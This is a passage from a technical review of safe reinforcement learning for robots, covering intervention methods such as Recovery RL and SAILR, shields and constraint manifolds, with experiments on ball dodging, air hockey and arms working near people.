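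Each method's score was its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one, counted over all of training. In six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. The researchers also tested a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles, using only an overhead camera to view the scene. On the robot, Recovery RL scored three times as high in a comparison with the Lagrangian method and unconstrained learning, with three runs per method.

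These results favour intervention, with some reservations. The score rewards a high number of successes relative to violations, but it does not measure how safe the robot is. A robot with 199 successes and 19 violations gets the same score of 10 as one with 19 successes and a single violation. The researchers also chose the discount factor and threshold to suit Recovery RL and reused them for the rival methods, although they tuned the penalty weights of most rivals separately. However, Recovery RL was less sensitive to its settings than the methods with a penalty weight.

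Thananjeyan and colleagues simulated a robot that had to pull a block out from among others, with and without another arm moving in and out of the workspace. In both versions, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the surroundings clearly beat the older methods, while a network that chose its evasive movement directly did much less well. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the risk estimate. The backup policy of Kiemel and colleagues is also a network without planning, but it learned from measured distances to obstacles and so does not inherit those errors.

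In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the risk had been detected but the evasion failed. A lower threshold might have given an earlier warning, but a better evasive policy may be more promising, as it is in Ball.

### Risk relative to the backup policy

Recovery RL has no proof that its interventions keep the CMDP's limit. Wagener and colleagues provide one for a related method, SAILR. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be an estimate of the discounted probability of failure if the backup policy $\mu$ takes over after action $a$, and $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ the same quantity if $\mu$ is in control from the start. SAILR intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold $\eta$:

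$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta.$$

This rule uses a fixed margin but compares the task policy's action with the backup policy's action instead of the safest one. If a ball is so close that the backup policy cannot escape either, the difference in risk between the two actions shrinks towards zero and the task policy stays in control. Wagener and colleagues see this as an advantage, since replacing actions is pointless where the backup policy cannot help.

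For a cautious estimate that never understates the risk, they prove that the probability of failure with intervention is at most

$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the backup policy's estimated risk from the starting states. An estimate that is sometimes too low adds a further term of the same form. The bound links the two kinds of limit, because it converts a threshold on single actions into a limit on the whole run. The exchange rate is steep, however. With $\gamma=0.99$, each action may add $\eta$ about a hundred times over. A threshold of 1% adds 100 percentage points to the bound, which then says nothing at all. Adding at most five points requires a threshold of 0.05%.

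The theorem also cannot guarantee a lower risk than that of the backup policy. In Ball, the backup policy alone has a discounted risk of about 10%, as calculated above, so the guaranteed bound would be no lower than that even with a threshold of zero.

SAILR then removes the constraint. Whenever the safeguard intervenes, the real robot continues safely under the backup policy, but the task policy's training data record the episode as ending there with a reward of −1. An ordinary learning algorithm can use these data without a cost limit, so there is no Lagrange multiplier to tune. A nearly optimal policy for this altered problem seldom triggers the safeguard and can even run without it, with the same guarantee apart from a small term for imperfect learning.

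The approach works because the relative rule ensures that every state has at least one action that passes. With a fixed threshold, every action may fail once a ball is near. Wagener and colleagues show that the best policy for the altered problem may then still trigger the safeguard, because rewards it has already collected can outweigh the penalty.

The price is lost performance. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that the return can be at most 100. If the safeguard would override the best safe policy in 5% of runs, with early interventions counting more, SAILR may lose up to

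$$\frac{2}{1-0.99}\times0.05=10$$

points of return. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR produced only a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard constrained methods did and still learned competitive policies. The largest gain thus came during training, where the constrained methods are weakest.

### What the learner experiences

Replacing an action changes the data the task policy learns from. If the task policy proposes swinging left, into the path of a ball, and the backup policy swings right instead, the algorithm has to attribute the next state and the reward to one of the two actions.

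Suppose the task policy proposes swinging left in front of a ball, and the robot swings right instead. If the policy learns from the action the robot carried out, it learns nothing about its own proposal and may make the same dangerous one again and again. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action together with the outcome of the replacement. The policy then learns the replacement as part of the environment's dynamics, in which trying to swing left in front of a ball moves the arm to the right. In the task of pulling out a block, Recovery RL rarely succeeded without this relabelling.

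With relabelling, every blocked action in a given state leads to the same result, so the learner cannot tell from the data which were nearly acceptable and which were reckless. The learner also sees fewer collisions, because the safeguard prevents some that the learner's proposals would have caused. If the replacement action happens to help with the task, the learner can even get more reward by proposing a dangerous action. A policy trained this way may depend on its safeguard and can be unsafe without it.

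In Kiemel's experiment, the humanoid robot ARMAR-6 performed better when it experienced interventions during training. A policy trained with the braking check reached 2.01 targets per second, compared with 1.86 when Kiemel added the check only after training. The check also replaced fewer of its actions, 9.1% instead of 23.0%. Training with the check recovered about a third of the performance lost by adding it afterwards.

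The reward contained no penalty for interventions, but the policy still learned to avoid them because braking slowed it down. This incentive may be weaker with an evasive backup policy, since a dodge can also move the hand towards its target.

An explicit penalty for each intervention is meant to strengthen the signal, but its size is hard to set. Thumm and colleagues tried several values in a simulated task where a robot must drive to the correct one of several buttons. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its performance collapsed.

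### Constrained learning on top of a shield

Because penalties worked so poorly, Thumm and colleagues looked for other ways to make interventions rarer. They kept a shield in place throughout, a generalised form of one from 2022 for robot arms near people. It calculates everywhere that the robot and the obstacles could be and lets a movement continue only if the robot can still stop before contact. The comparison therefore concerned how often the robot had to make an emergency stop, and avoiding collisions was the shield's job in every case. The three main candidates were:

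- **Proactive replacement.** Before the robot starts an action, the computer checks the whole action plus a stop at its end. If the check fails, it tries random alternatives until one passes. If none does, the robot performs a neutral action, such as not moving.
- **Proactive projection.** The computer looks for a safe target position close to the intended one, for example by shortening the movement before it reaches an obstacle.
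- **Constrained learning.** Each emergency intervention has a cost of 1, and the PID-Lagrangian method trains the policy to stay below a limit.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm with six joints had to reach a target while a human figure replayed recorded movements. With the shield alone, emergency interventions occurred in 2.5% of steps, or about ten times in a full 400-step episode. The rate was as high as 7.5% at the start of training. Replacement and projection both reduced it to about 0.25%, or one intervention per episode. Replacement did not reduce performance, while projection reduced it slightly. The PID-Lagrangian method produced no policy that both performed well and needed few interventions, even after an extensive search for better settings. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task.

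The experiment shows that a cost limit can be hard to meet even when a shield already handles collision avoidance. It does not show that constrained learning generally fails near people, because it used only one constrained algorithm and five training runs per method. Replacement and projection had an easier task because they had access to the obstacles' possible positions and could correct an action before it began. The constrained policy had to learn which actions to avoid from a count of interventions, and its observations included the distance to the person's head but not the position of the hands.

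Results were more mixed in simpler simulated driving tasks, with ten runs per method. Projection sharply reduced interventions with little loss of performance. Replacement helped less because its random search often found no acceptable action. The PID-Lagrangian method performed worse than projection overall, but it had one clear success in the button task, where it considerably reduced wrong presses. A button there can change from right to wrong while the robot is touching it. Stopping doesn't protect against this, so Thumm and colleagues had to exclude the buttons from the shield. The PID-Lagrangian method could still help because it needs no safe state. Thumm and colleagues conclude that constrained learning suits limits that are hard to shield and not critical for safety. Wrong button presses fit this description because the robot can make many of them while it learns, whereas it can't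 be allowed to learn by colliding with people.

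## What has been shown for thrown balls, ball games and other moving objects?

A ball can be a danger to a robot or the object of its task. In dodgeball, the robot fails if the ball touches it. In air hockey or table tennis, it has to touch the puck or ball, which is usually too light to do damage. The danger is the robot's own arm, which swings fast near a table, the robot's body and sometimes an opponent. An air hockey robot can stop at any time and be safe, so braking works as a fallback, unlike in dodgeball.

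Kiemel and colleagues study dodging, as do three 2026 papers on humanoid robots. The work on air hockey is about keeping a fast robot arm within bounds.

### Reaching for targets while balls fly

Kiemel and colleagues trained task policies to touch randomly placed target points, keeping the backup policy and the risk network active in both training and testing. They compared the state-and-action version of the network with the full forecast, which receives the obstacles' predicted next state. For each run, they fixed the risk threshold so that the backup policy replaced a chosen share of the untrained policy's actions. Each cell gives the result for the state-and-action version first, then for the full forecast. The last column is the product of the two before it.

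| Actions replaced at the start | Targets per second | Mean time until collision | Targets per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 15% | 0.70 / 0.71 | 69 s / 69 s | 48 / 49 |
| Ball, 30% | 0.52 / 0.51 | 89 s / 83 s | 46 / 42 |
| Space, 14% | 1.01 / 0.94 | 423 s / 887 s | 430 / 830 |
| Space, 16.5% | 0.93 / 0.90 | 428 s / 1,647 s | 400 / 1,480 |

In Ball, the arm reached targets but had a collision about once a minute. Stricter intervention slowed the arm by about a quarter and raised the mean time until collision from 69 s to between 83 and 89 s. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the arm touched 42 to 49 targets per collision at either setting. An operator with a fixed number of targets to reach would gain nothing from the stricter threshold, because a slower arm spends more time in front of the balls.

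With the stricter threshold, the working arm was about as safe as one that does nothing but dodge, which lasted 85.4 s.

In Space, where the obstacles follow known orbits, the arm lasted much longer before colliding. The full forecast doubled the time until collision at the looser threshold and nearly quadrupled it at the stricter one, with a small loss of speed. The backup policy alone lasted more than 40,000 s, so most of the remaining collisions probably came from risky actions that the network let through. Kiemel and colleagues give one value per setting, without error bars, and describe the results only as tendencies, because the outcome also depends on which task policy the training happens to produce.

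### Throwing balls from a distance

In a second task, Kiemel and colleagues attached a tube to the simulated arm and had basketball hoops move around it. The task policy controls the joints and the speed at which a ball leaves the tube, and it earns a reward for each ball that goes through a hoop. The backup policies were the same as in the reaching task, and the risk estimates came from the state-and-action networks.

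| | Space | Ball | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoops scored per second, untrained | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Hoops scored per second, trained | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Mean time until collision, untrained | 831.5 s | 78.4 s | 1,258.1 s |
| Mean time until collision, trained | >20,000 s | 86.2 s | >20,000 s |

In Space and Human, the arm became much safer as it learned the task, probably because it can score from a distance. A reaching arm has to keep moving its hand to points that an obstacle may also pass through, whereas a throwing arm can stay where obstacles rarely or never come. With the same type of risk network, the trained reaching policies in Space lasted less than 430 s before a collision, and the throwing policies lasted at least 46 times as long. A safety figure for such a method is therefore of little use unless the task is reported with it.

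In Ball, training hardly changed the time until collision, because the arm has nowhere to withdraw to. The time was 86.2 s, again close to that of the backup policy alone. The arm scored about 119 hoops per collision, which is a good rate, but it still collided about 40 times an hour.

The safety check does not cover balls the arm itself throws, because the risk network receives only the joint part of the action. A ball that flew past a hoop and hit the simulated person would not count as an arm collision. This hardly matters with soft balls, but a robot that threw heavier objects would need a separate check.

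### A rival method and a real arm

Kiemel and colleagues also compared their method with one that Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana published in 2018. At each step, the 2018 method solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy a list of constraints. If the constraints conflict, for instance when two obstacles approach from opposite sides, the program has no solution.

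In Space, Kiemel and colleagues removed the table, ignored self-collisions and modelled the obstacles and the end of the arm as spheres to keep the number of constraints low.

| | Quadratic program | Backup policy and risk network |
|---|---|---|
| Actions adjusted, untrained | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Mean time until collision, untrained | 35.6 s | 855.2 s |
| Targets per second, trained | 0.70 | 0.82 |
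| Mean time until collision, trained | 2,216.6 s | 4,325.2 s |

Before training, when the robot acted almost at random, the arm lasted 24 times as long with the learned backup policy as with the quadratic program, although fewer of its actions were changed. After training, it lasted about twice as long. A plausible explanation is that the policy trained with the quadratic program learned to avoid situations in which the constraints conflict. Kiemel and colleagues compared the backup policy with only one other method, in the most predictable of the three environments, and did not repeat the comparison with thrown balls.

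They then ran a reaching policy from Space on a real KUKA iiwa arm, assuming that the space station and the asteroid moved exactly as in training. The test, recorded on video, shows that the networks are fast enough and that a real arm can follow the movements they produce. They did not test whether the robot can detect a real object and avoid it in time.

### Real throws at a humanoid robot

Yang, Li and Ames (2026), in *PAC-MAN*, threw real balls at a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that saw them only through a depth camera on its head. The robot's only task was to dodge and stay upright, so the experiment shows how good an evasive policy can be, but not how well a robot can do other work while such a policy protects it.

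The training uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Here it is the gap $h_i$ between the ball and each part $i$ of the robot's body, with a small margin. The gap must not close too quickly:

$$\dot h_i+\alpha h_i\ge 0.$$

With $\alpha=1$ per second, the value in *PAC-MAN*, a ball 1 m away from the robot's hand may approach it at no more than 1 m/s. A thrown ball is faster than that, so the robot can't avoid a violation, but it can reduce it by moving its hand out of the line of flight. During training, the policy loses reward based on the worst violation anywhere on the robot's body. After training, nothing checks or replaces the policy's actions.

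In simulation, the balls started 2 to 3 m in front of the robot and flew for about 0.6 s. A robot that stood still avoided only 4% of them. The table shows how many throws the robot dodged without falling when it walked back to its place after each throw.

| Use of the barrier | Head camera | Exact position and speed of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 96% |
| Gap to each body part, in training only | 89% | 93% |
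| Stricter rule for all joints, in training only | 76% | 95% |
| Stricter rule, also enforced while the robot moves | 90% | 98% |

The stricter rule made the robot perform worse when it had only the camera. Yang and colleagues suspect that a policy cannot learn to respect distances it perceives too poorly. Enforcing the rule during operation gave the best result in both columns, which supports checking each action before the robot carries it out. But even in the camera column, this check used the ball's exact position and speed, which the simulator supplied and the real robot could not measure well enough. Kiemel and colleagues assume equally good information in Ball.

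On the real robot, Yang and colleagues used the policy that had learned from the gap to each body part, and it dodged 19 of 20 balls that people threw from the front. With so few throws, the 95% confidence interval for the share of hits runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The balls that missed passed between 5 cm and 1.7 m outside the safety margin around the robot, so some might also have missed a robot that stood still. Yang and colleagues report results for a motionless robot only in simulation.

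A humanoid can duck, lean or step aside, whereas an arm bolted to a table can only fold out of the way. The G1 also had time to recover between throws. The G1's 95% is therefore no evidence that the arm in Ball could do as well with a better policy.

### How much to tell the robot about the ball

Kiemel and colleagues gave their policy the ball's exact motion, while Yang and colleagues gave theirs a 16-by-9-pixel image and a few earlier ones. *Move, Don't Think* (Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of input for a dodging policy. The simulated humanoid, a Unitree H1-2, had 64 proximity sensors spread over its body. Balls with a radius of 15 cm flew at it from 2 to 3 m away at 4 to 6 m/s, and an episode succeeded if the robot stayed upright and untouched for three seconds.

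The researchers kept the neural network and the amount of training small to find out which input leads to the fastest learning. The next table gives the median number of training rounds the robot needed to succeed in a quarter of its episodes, with a maximum of 3,000 rounds.

| Input | Without a forecast | With a forecast of the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position of the ball | 427 | 770 |
| Shortest distance from each sensor (64 numbers) | 1,026 | 2,024 |
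| Compressed sensor readings (512 numbers) | 2,082 | 2,663 |
| All sensor readings (4,096 numbers) | More than 3,000 | – |

The policy learned faster when given fewer numbers, even though the reduction discarded information about the ball's direction. Adding a forecast of when and where the ball would hit slowed learning in every case. In Space, a forecast of the obstacles' next state made the arm much safer, but Kiemel and colleagues fed that forecast to a risk network trained separately on many simulated runs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues gave theirs to a small policy that had to learn to use it within a tight training budget. Their finding concerns the speed of learning and does not show that forecasts make a fully trained robot less safe. The study was entirely in simulation, with sensors free of noise and delay.

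### Walking among moving obstacles

Unlike a dodging humanoid, a robot that walks to a goal has a task to complete. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DODGER*, trained a policy that chooses walking commands for the Unitree G1 ten times a second, while a separate, already trained policy moves the legs. Their barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle:

$$v_{\text{approach}}\le\lambda\,v_{\text{side}}^2+\mu.$$

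A high sideways speed $v_{\text{side}}$ relative to the obstacle allows a faster approach, because the robot is then passing by. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ change with the situation and make the rule stricter as the obstacle comes closer.

A safety filter normally replaces a command that breaks such a rule. Park and colleagues argue that a policy trained behind a filter gets too little experience of what its own actions lead to. *DODGER* still computes the filtered command at each step, but the simulated robot carries out the policy's own command. The further that command is from the filtered one, the more reward the policy loses. A violation also multiplies the positive rewards by $1-\delta$, as if there were a chance $\delta$ that the episode had ended there.

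The comparison below shows how many simulated steps each method needed to reach the goal among 20 moving obstacles in at least 95% of test runs. The limit was 600 million steps for the slower obstacles and 1,200 million for the faster ones.

| Training method | Obstacles up to 0.6 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| *DODGER* | 114 million | 536 million |
| Filtered commands, penalty for the most critical obstacle | 277 million | Not reached (88.5%) |
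| Filtered commands, penalties for all obstacles added up | Not reached (72.3%) | Not reached (0.4%) |

This is evidence against filtering actions during training, at least for this kind of filter. Kiemel found the opposite with the braking check, as ARMAR-6 performed better when the check had already been active during training. The two results are compatible, because Kiemel kept the check running after training, while Park and colleagues removed the filter and needed a policy that works without it. Their approach also relies on a simulator, because the robot can collide any number of times while it learns.

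After training, Park and colleagues had a real G1 walk to a goal among five pedestrians, using a laser scanner and no filter. It arrived without a collision, although its perception system made serious errors. The detector merged two people into one obstacle and later inferred movement from a change in its outline. It also estimated another person's speed at 0.895 m/s, above the 0.8 m/s used in training. The robot broke the barrier rule three times, but its estimated distance to the pedestrians stayed positive. A single documented run is weak evidence about the collision rate, and the pedestrians may have helped avoid collisions, as with Fraichard's museum guides.

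### Learning air hockey on a real table

The dodging robots learned in simulation, where a collision does no damage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) let a real KUKA iiwa arm continue learning by trial and error on an air hockey table. Their method, ATACOM, needs no backup policy because it translates every action into a permitted movement.

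Engineers first write each safety rule as a function $k(s)$ that must not exceed zero. For the edge of the table, $-k(s)$ could be the distance that the mallet still has left. The method adds a variable $\mu\ge0$ for this remaining distance, so that

$$k(s)+\mu=0.$$

The combinations of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. Each action of the policy is a direction along this surface, so it cannot leave the surface. As the mallet nears the edge, $\mu$ shrinks, and so does the speed at which any action can move the mallet closer. Kiemel's mapping for joint limits has the same effect on a joint near the end of its travel.

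For air hockey, Liu and colleagues wrote 21 such rules by hand, so the arm learned only how to hit the puck. Fourteen rules keep the seven joints within their ranges. The other seven keep the mallet at table height and within the table's edges, and keep the upper parts of the arm clear of the table. In simulation, the arm broke a rule in 0.1% of episodes when the assumed speed limits matched the real ones. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the control rate of 50 commands per second and to small deviations from the commanded movement.

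A policy that scored in 87% of simulated attempts scored in 12% on the real table. After 3,000 episodes of training there, which took about 24 hours with a second robot putting the puck back, it scored in 71%. A conventional planning method scored in 30%. Liu and colleagues tested the arm every 500 episodes, and the largest violation of the safety rules in these tests stayed close to zero. This is strong evidence that a fast arm can learn on real hardware without damaging itself or the table, if people can write down the rules in advance and the hazards don't move.

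The method performs worse when obstacles move. Liu and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot, modelled as a point on a plane, that had to reach a target among ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns.

| Information about the obstacles' speed | Half the robot's top speed | Equal to it | 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 90% | 87% |
| Calculated from noisy positions | 93% | 64% | 58% |
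| None, obstacles treated as stationary | 55% | 34% | 24% |

Even if the robot has exact speeds for the obstacles, it can fail because an obstacle moves faster than it does or because several obstacles together leave it no permitted direction. The rules cover only the next step, so the robot may also enter an inevitable collision state, for example by moving into a gap that then closes.

Learning the rules from experience would save engineers the work of writing them. According to *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a version of ATACOM that does this cannot yet solve air hockey with a seven-joint arm, and the robot has to visit unsafe states to learn where they are. The task is also difficult for methods with a cost limit. For a comparison, *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) let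 the mallet move up to 2 cm above or below table height, instead of requiring it to stay exactly at that height, to make exploration easier for two Lagrangian methods and a third constrained method.

### Counting violations in a competition

Air hockey is also one of the few ball games in which robots from independent teams have been scored for safety under the same rules. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The teams developed their players in one simulator, and the organisers tested the players in another that added disturbances, lost observations and an imperfect model of the robot.

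For each episode of up to ten seconds, a player received three penalty points if the mallet left the permitted area or height, two if a joint exceeded its range and one if a joint moved too fast. Slow computation added between half a point and two points. A player with at most 500 points in 1,000 episodes counted as deployable. This standard is lenient, since a player could break the mallet rule in 166 of 1,000 episodes and still pass.

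The organisers found that players that learned safety from penalties could follow the rules in familiar situations but fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. Teams that used more engineered components, such as calculating the joint angles for a desired mallet position, followed the rules better. The winner of the qualifying round mostly imitated movements computed by optimal control, while the runner-up used reinforcement learning throughout.

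The three best teams then played complete games on real KUKA arms, but only after the organisers had added another safety layer and helped to tune the players by hand. A rod connected the mallet to the arm, a design meant for players that do not strictly obey the rules. Every team played considerably worse than in simulation. Protection for the real table thus came largely from engineering around the learned policies, even for players that had done well in the simulated tests. More recent work on the constraint manifold has returned to simulation. For example, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two simulated air hockey tasks and a simulated flying robot.

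Table tennis and badminton pose the same kind of problem with less time to react. Yang and colleagues mention HITTER, a humanoid table tennis robot that has to predict the ball, plan a stroke and move its whole body in under a second. Rally length would measure how well such a robot plays, but judging its safety would require counting how often the racket or arm came too close to the table, the robot's own body or a player. In table tennis singles, the opponent stands at the far end of the table, but a doubles partner in either sport moves within reach of the racket.

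## What has been shown for robots that learn near people?

A person's hand can change direction at any moment, unlike a ball in the air, which follows a parabola. The simplest test of how a robot handles this is the Human environment of Kiemel and colleagues, which simulates a person at a table.

### Reaching where the hands are

Kiemel and colleagues trained policies for the same reaching task as in Ball and Space. Each table cell gives the result for the state-and-action version of the risk network, then the result for the full forecast. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

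| Actions replaced at the start | Actions replaced after training | Targets per second | Mean time until collision | Targets per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 10.0% / 12.7% | 0.79 / 0.70 | 96 s / 114 s | 76 / 80 |
| 7.5% | 16.3% / 16.8% | 0.49 / 0.63 | 191 s / 139 s | 94 / 88 |

One arm had between 19 and 38 collisions an hour. Another arm, which threw balls through hoops, had the same environment, backup policy and type of risk network, but lasted more than 20,000 s, at least 100 times as long as the first.

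As in Space, the throwing arm can probably stay away from the danger, while the reaching arm has to go wherever the next target appears. Kiemel and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results support it. Before training, when its movements were almost random, the throwing arm lasted 1,258 s, while the trained reaching arms lasted at most 191 s. This comparison is inexact because the throwing task may have used a different threshold. The share of replaced actions also rose at both thresholds as the reaching policies improved, which means they proposed risky actions more often.

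Errors in the risk network may also contribute. The network learned from random states and actions, so it may be less accurate for purposeful movements. Training may also favour actions whose risk the network underestimates, because those actions pass the check and earn their reward. These errors would matter less for a throwing arm that stays away from the hands. To distinguish between the two explanations, one could place all the targets outside the figure's reach and see whether the collisions almost disappear.

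The figures in the table could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a real workbench. A real person would avoid some of the collisions but might also lean across the bench, and a camera could only estimate how the person's arms move. The measure also counts every contact as a collision, whether the robot brushes a sleeve or hits a hand at full speed.

### Stopping before anyone could touch the arm

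In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), Thumm and Althoff use a shield that guarantees passive safety even though the person's next movement is unknown. They do not estimate how likely a contact is. The shield is an early form of the one in the 2023 study by Thumm, Pelat and Althoff.

The task policy chooses a new target posture for a simulated arm with six joints every 0.2 s. The shield checks the movement every 4 ms, or 50 times per action:

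1. The computer plans the next 4 ms of the movement towards the target posture, followed by hard braking along the same path.
2. It encloses the space that each part of the arm will sweep through before it stops in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends.
3. It draws similar capsules around every place that the person's body could reach in the same time.
4. If no robot capsule touches a human one, the arm carries out the 4 ms of movement.
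5. Otherwise, the arm brakes along the path that passed the previous check. It resumes its task once a new movement passes.

The proof is the same induction as for braking among stationary objects, except that the check covers every movement the person could make, while the background simulation covers only one.

The calculation assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a value from the safety standard ISO 13855. The person's capsules therefore grow quickly, and the arm has to brake hard. A joint turning at speed $v$, with a maximum deceleration $a$ and a maximum jerk $j$, needs the time

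$$T=\frac{v}{a}+\frac{a}{j}$$

to stop. At Thumm and Althoff's top speed of 2 rad/s and their braking limits of 10 rad/s² and 400 rad/s³, this is 0.225 s, in which a hand can cover 45 cm. With the gentler limits that apply to normal movement, stopping would take 1.13 s, and the hand could cover 2.3 m. The arm could then hardly ever move at full speed with someone at the table.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield against a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up to the table and works with a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 cm and the starting time by up to a second. The recorded person could not react to the robot.

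When goals were chosen at random, a policy trained without the shield hit the person while moving in about 20% of episodes. The policy trained with the shield never did, and both policies reached about 65% of their goals. In a second experiment, the person stood directly between the robot and the goal. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy learned to go round the person, probably because collisions did not keep ending its episodes before it could find a route.

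The proof already rules out collisions with a moving arm, as long as the simulation satisfies the proof's assumptions. The experiments show that a policy can still learn under such a strict check.

### What the stopping check leaves out

In the experiment with random goals, about 10% of the shielded episodes ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff call a safe collision. An episode lasts at most 20 s, so such a contact happened at least once every 200 s on average. By the measure of Kiemel and colleagues, which counts every contact, the shielded arm did about as well as the reaching arm in Human, even though the shielded arm was always standing still when touched. The environments differ too much for a close comparison, but measured safety depends heavily on which contacts are counted.

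Walking into a stationary arm may cause only a bruise, but it is more serious if the arm is holding a blade or a hot drink. The shield does not account for what the arm is holding.

The guarantee also fails if someone moves faster than 2 m/s or if the sensors misjudge a position by more than the assumed error. Thumm and Althoff suggest measuring positions with a motion-capture system. Light curtains, which detect when someone crosses a beam, would also work, but the robot would have to move more cautiously. The proof also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, though Thumm and Althoff point to an extension that allows for deviations. They had not yet tried the learned policy on a real robot.

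The shield reduces performance when the workspace is crowded. About 25% of the episodes with random goals ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

### Allowing contact but limiting its force

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, dropped the requirement to stop before any contact. Their SARA shield lets a moving robot touch a person if its kinetic energy is below the thresholds for pain and injury for the body part concerned. The kinetic energy of a mass $m$ at speed $v$ is

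$$E=\tfrac12mv^2,$$

so halving the speed reduces the energy to a quarter. For example, if 4 kg of the arm are moving and the limit is 0.5 J, the arm may move at up to 0.5 m/s. It can therefore keep working slowly near a person instead of stopping.

The permitted energy depends on the kind of contact. A hand caught between the gripper and the table can't give way as a hand in the open can, so the forces are much higher. The shield therefore calculates which contacts could trap a body part and checks the energy separately for each type of contact. Thumm and colleagues report that the robot stayed within the energy limits in their experiments and performed significantly better than with earlier methods.

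Limiting a robot's kinetic energy controls the impact, but does not by itself limit how hard the robot presses afterwards. An arm pushing slowly against a trapped hand has almost no kinetic energy but can still crush the hand. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), defines safe contact by limits on the size of the force, how fast it rises and its impulse, which is the force added up over time. These limits can be stricter for fragile surfaces or for certain phases of a task.

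Industrial safety standards describe two ways to protect people near robots. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps far enough from people to stop before anyone can touch it. Thumm and Althoff based their shield on this rule, citing a 2021 text of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below limits set for each part of the body. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, describes both methods for robots that share a workspace with people, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated much of its content.

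These rules limit the robot's movements regardless of which program chose them, so a shield can in principle satisfy the rules without anyone examining the neural network. A long mean time until collision satisfies neither rule, because it does not guarantee a stop or a gentle contact. Under the standards, an arm with a risk network would therefore still need one of these checks to work beside people.

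### A cup of water past a distracted person

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used ATACOM, a method that turns every action into a permitted movement, to train a robot to work beside a person. The robot, a TIAGo++ with arms on a wheeled base, had to deliver a cup of water without spilling it.

The safety rule is a minimum distance. A neural network estimates the distance $d$ from any point in space to the surface of the person's body in its current posture $q_o$. For each of several points $p_i$ on the robot, the rule is

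$$\delta_i-d(p_i,q_o)\le 0,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the distance to keep. The method also uses the person's current velocity.

For training, Liu and colleagues recorded a person moving near the table without regard to a robot, and played the recording from a random point in each episode. The robot had an average of 9.2 collisions in two million training steps, with a standard deviation of 8.1 between runs. If the robot received 30 commands per second, as in the paper's manipulation tasks, two million steps are 18.5 hours of movement, with about one collision every two hours.

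This is about 40 times as long as the best reaching result in Human, even though the cup task result includes the early stages of learning. However, the tasks and the people's movements differ. A recorded person probably makes fewer sudden approaches than a figure that constantly reaches for random points. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from the method.

Liu and colleagues then tested the finished policy next to a real person, whom they told to look at a phone and ignore the robot while reaching for an object on the table. There were no collisions in 25 trials, and the closest approach averaged 18.5 cm. The robot delivered the cup, which held granulated sugar instead of water, without a spill in 96% of trials.

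The person ignored the robot, so the robot had to do all the avoiding. But 25 trials is a small number. A robot with a 10% chance of colliding in each trial would still have a 7% chance of completing all 25 without a collision. A motion-capture system also gave the robot accurate tracking of the person, and Liu and colleagues say the method requires perfect perception.

### Choosing a task away from the person

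If the danger comes from reaching into a person's space, the robot can reduce it by doing another part of the job first. Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025) developed a system that learns to do this in *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*. A person and a seven-joint Franka Panda arm clear blocks from a table into a bin, and the robot has to take half of them.

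In this system, a learned task policy chooses where to go next, based on a coarse map of the remaining blocks and the person's arms. A conventional motion planner then finds a path and repeatedly checks whether an arm is blocking it. Each check takes about 25 microseconds, so the computer can check often and replan only when necessary. In the team's tests, frequent replanning led to longer paths and more failures.

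The policy gains reward for every block it clears. It loses reward if the chosen place is occupied, if the motion planner has to find new paths, or if the chosen place is far from the nearest block. The reward therefore favors avoiding parts of the table where the person is busy, even if a path to them is currently free.

During training, the person was simulated as two arms that moved at random around one part of the table. That part changed from episode to episode, and the arms did not react to the robot. In 20 simulated runs per method, the trained policy chose fewer occupied places and caused less replanning than three simple rules: picking at random, following a fixed order, and taking any block that was currently free. It also did better than these rules when the arms moved over the whole table, which they had not done in training.

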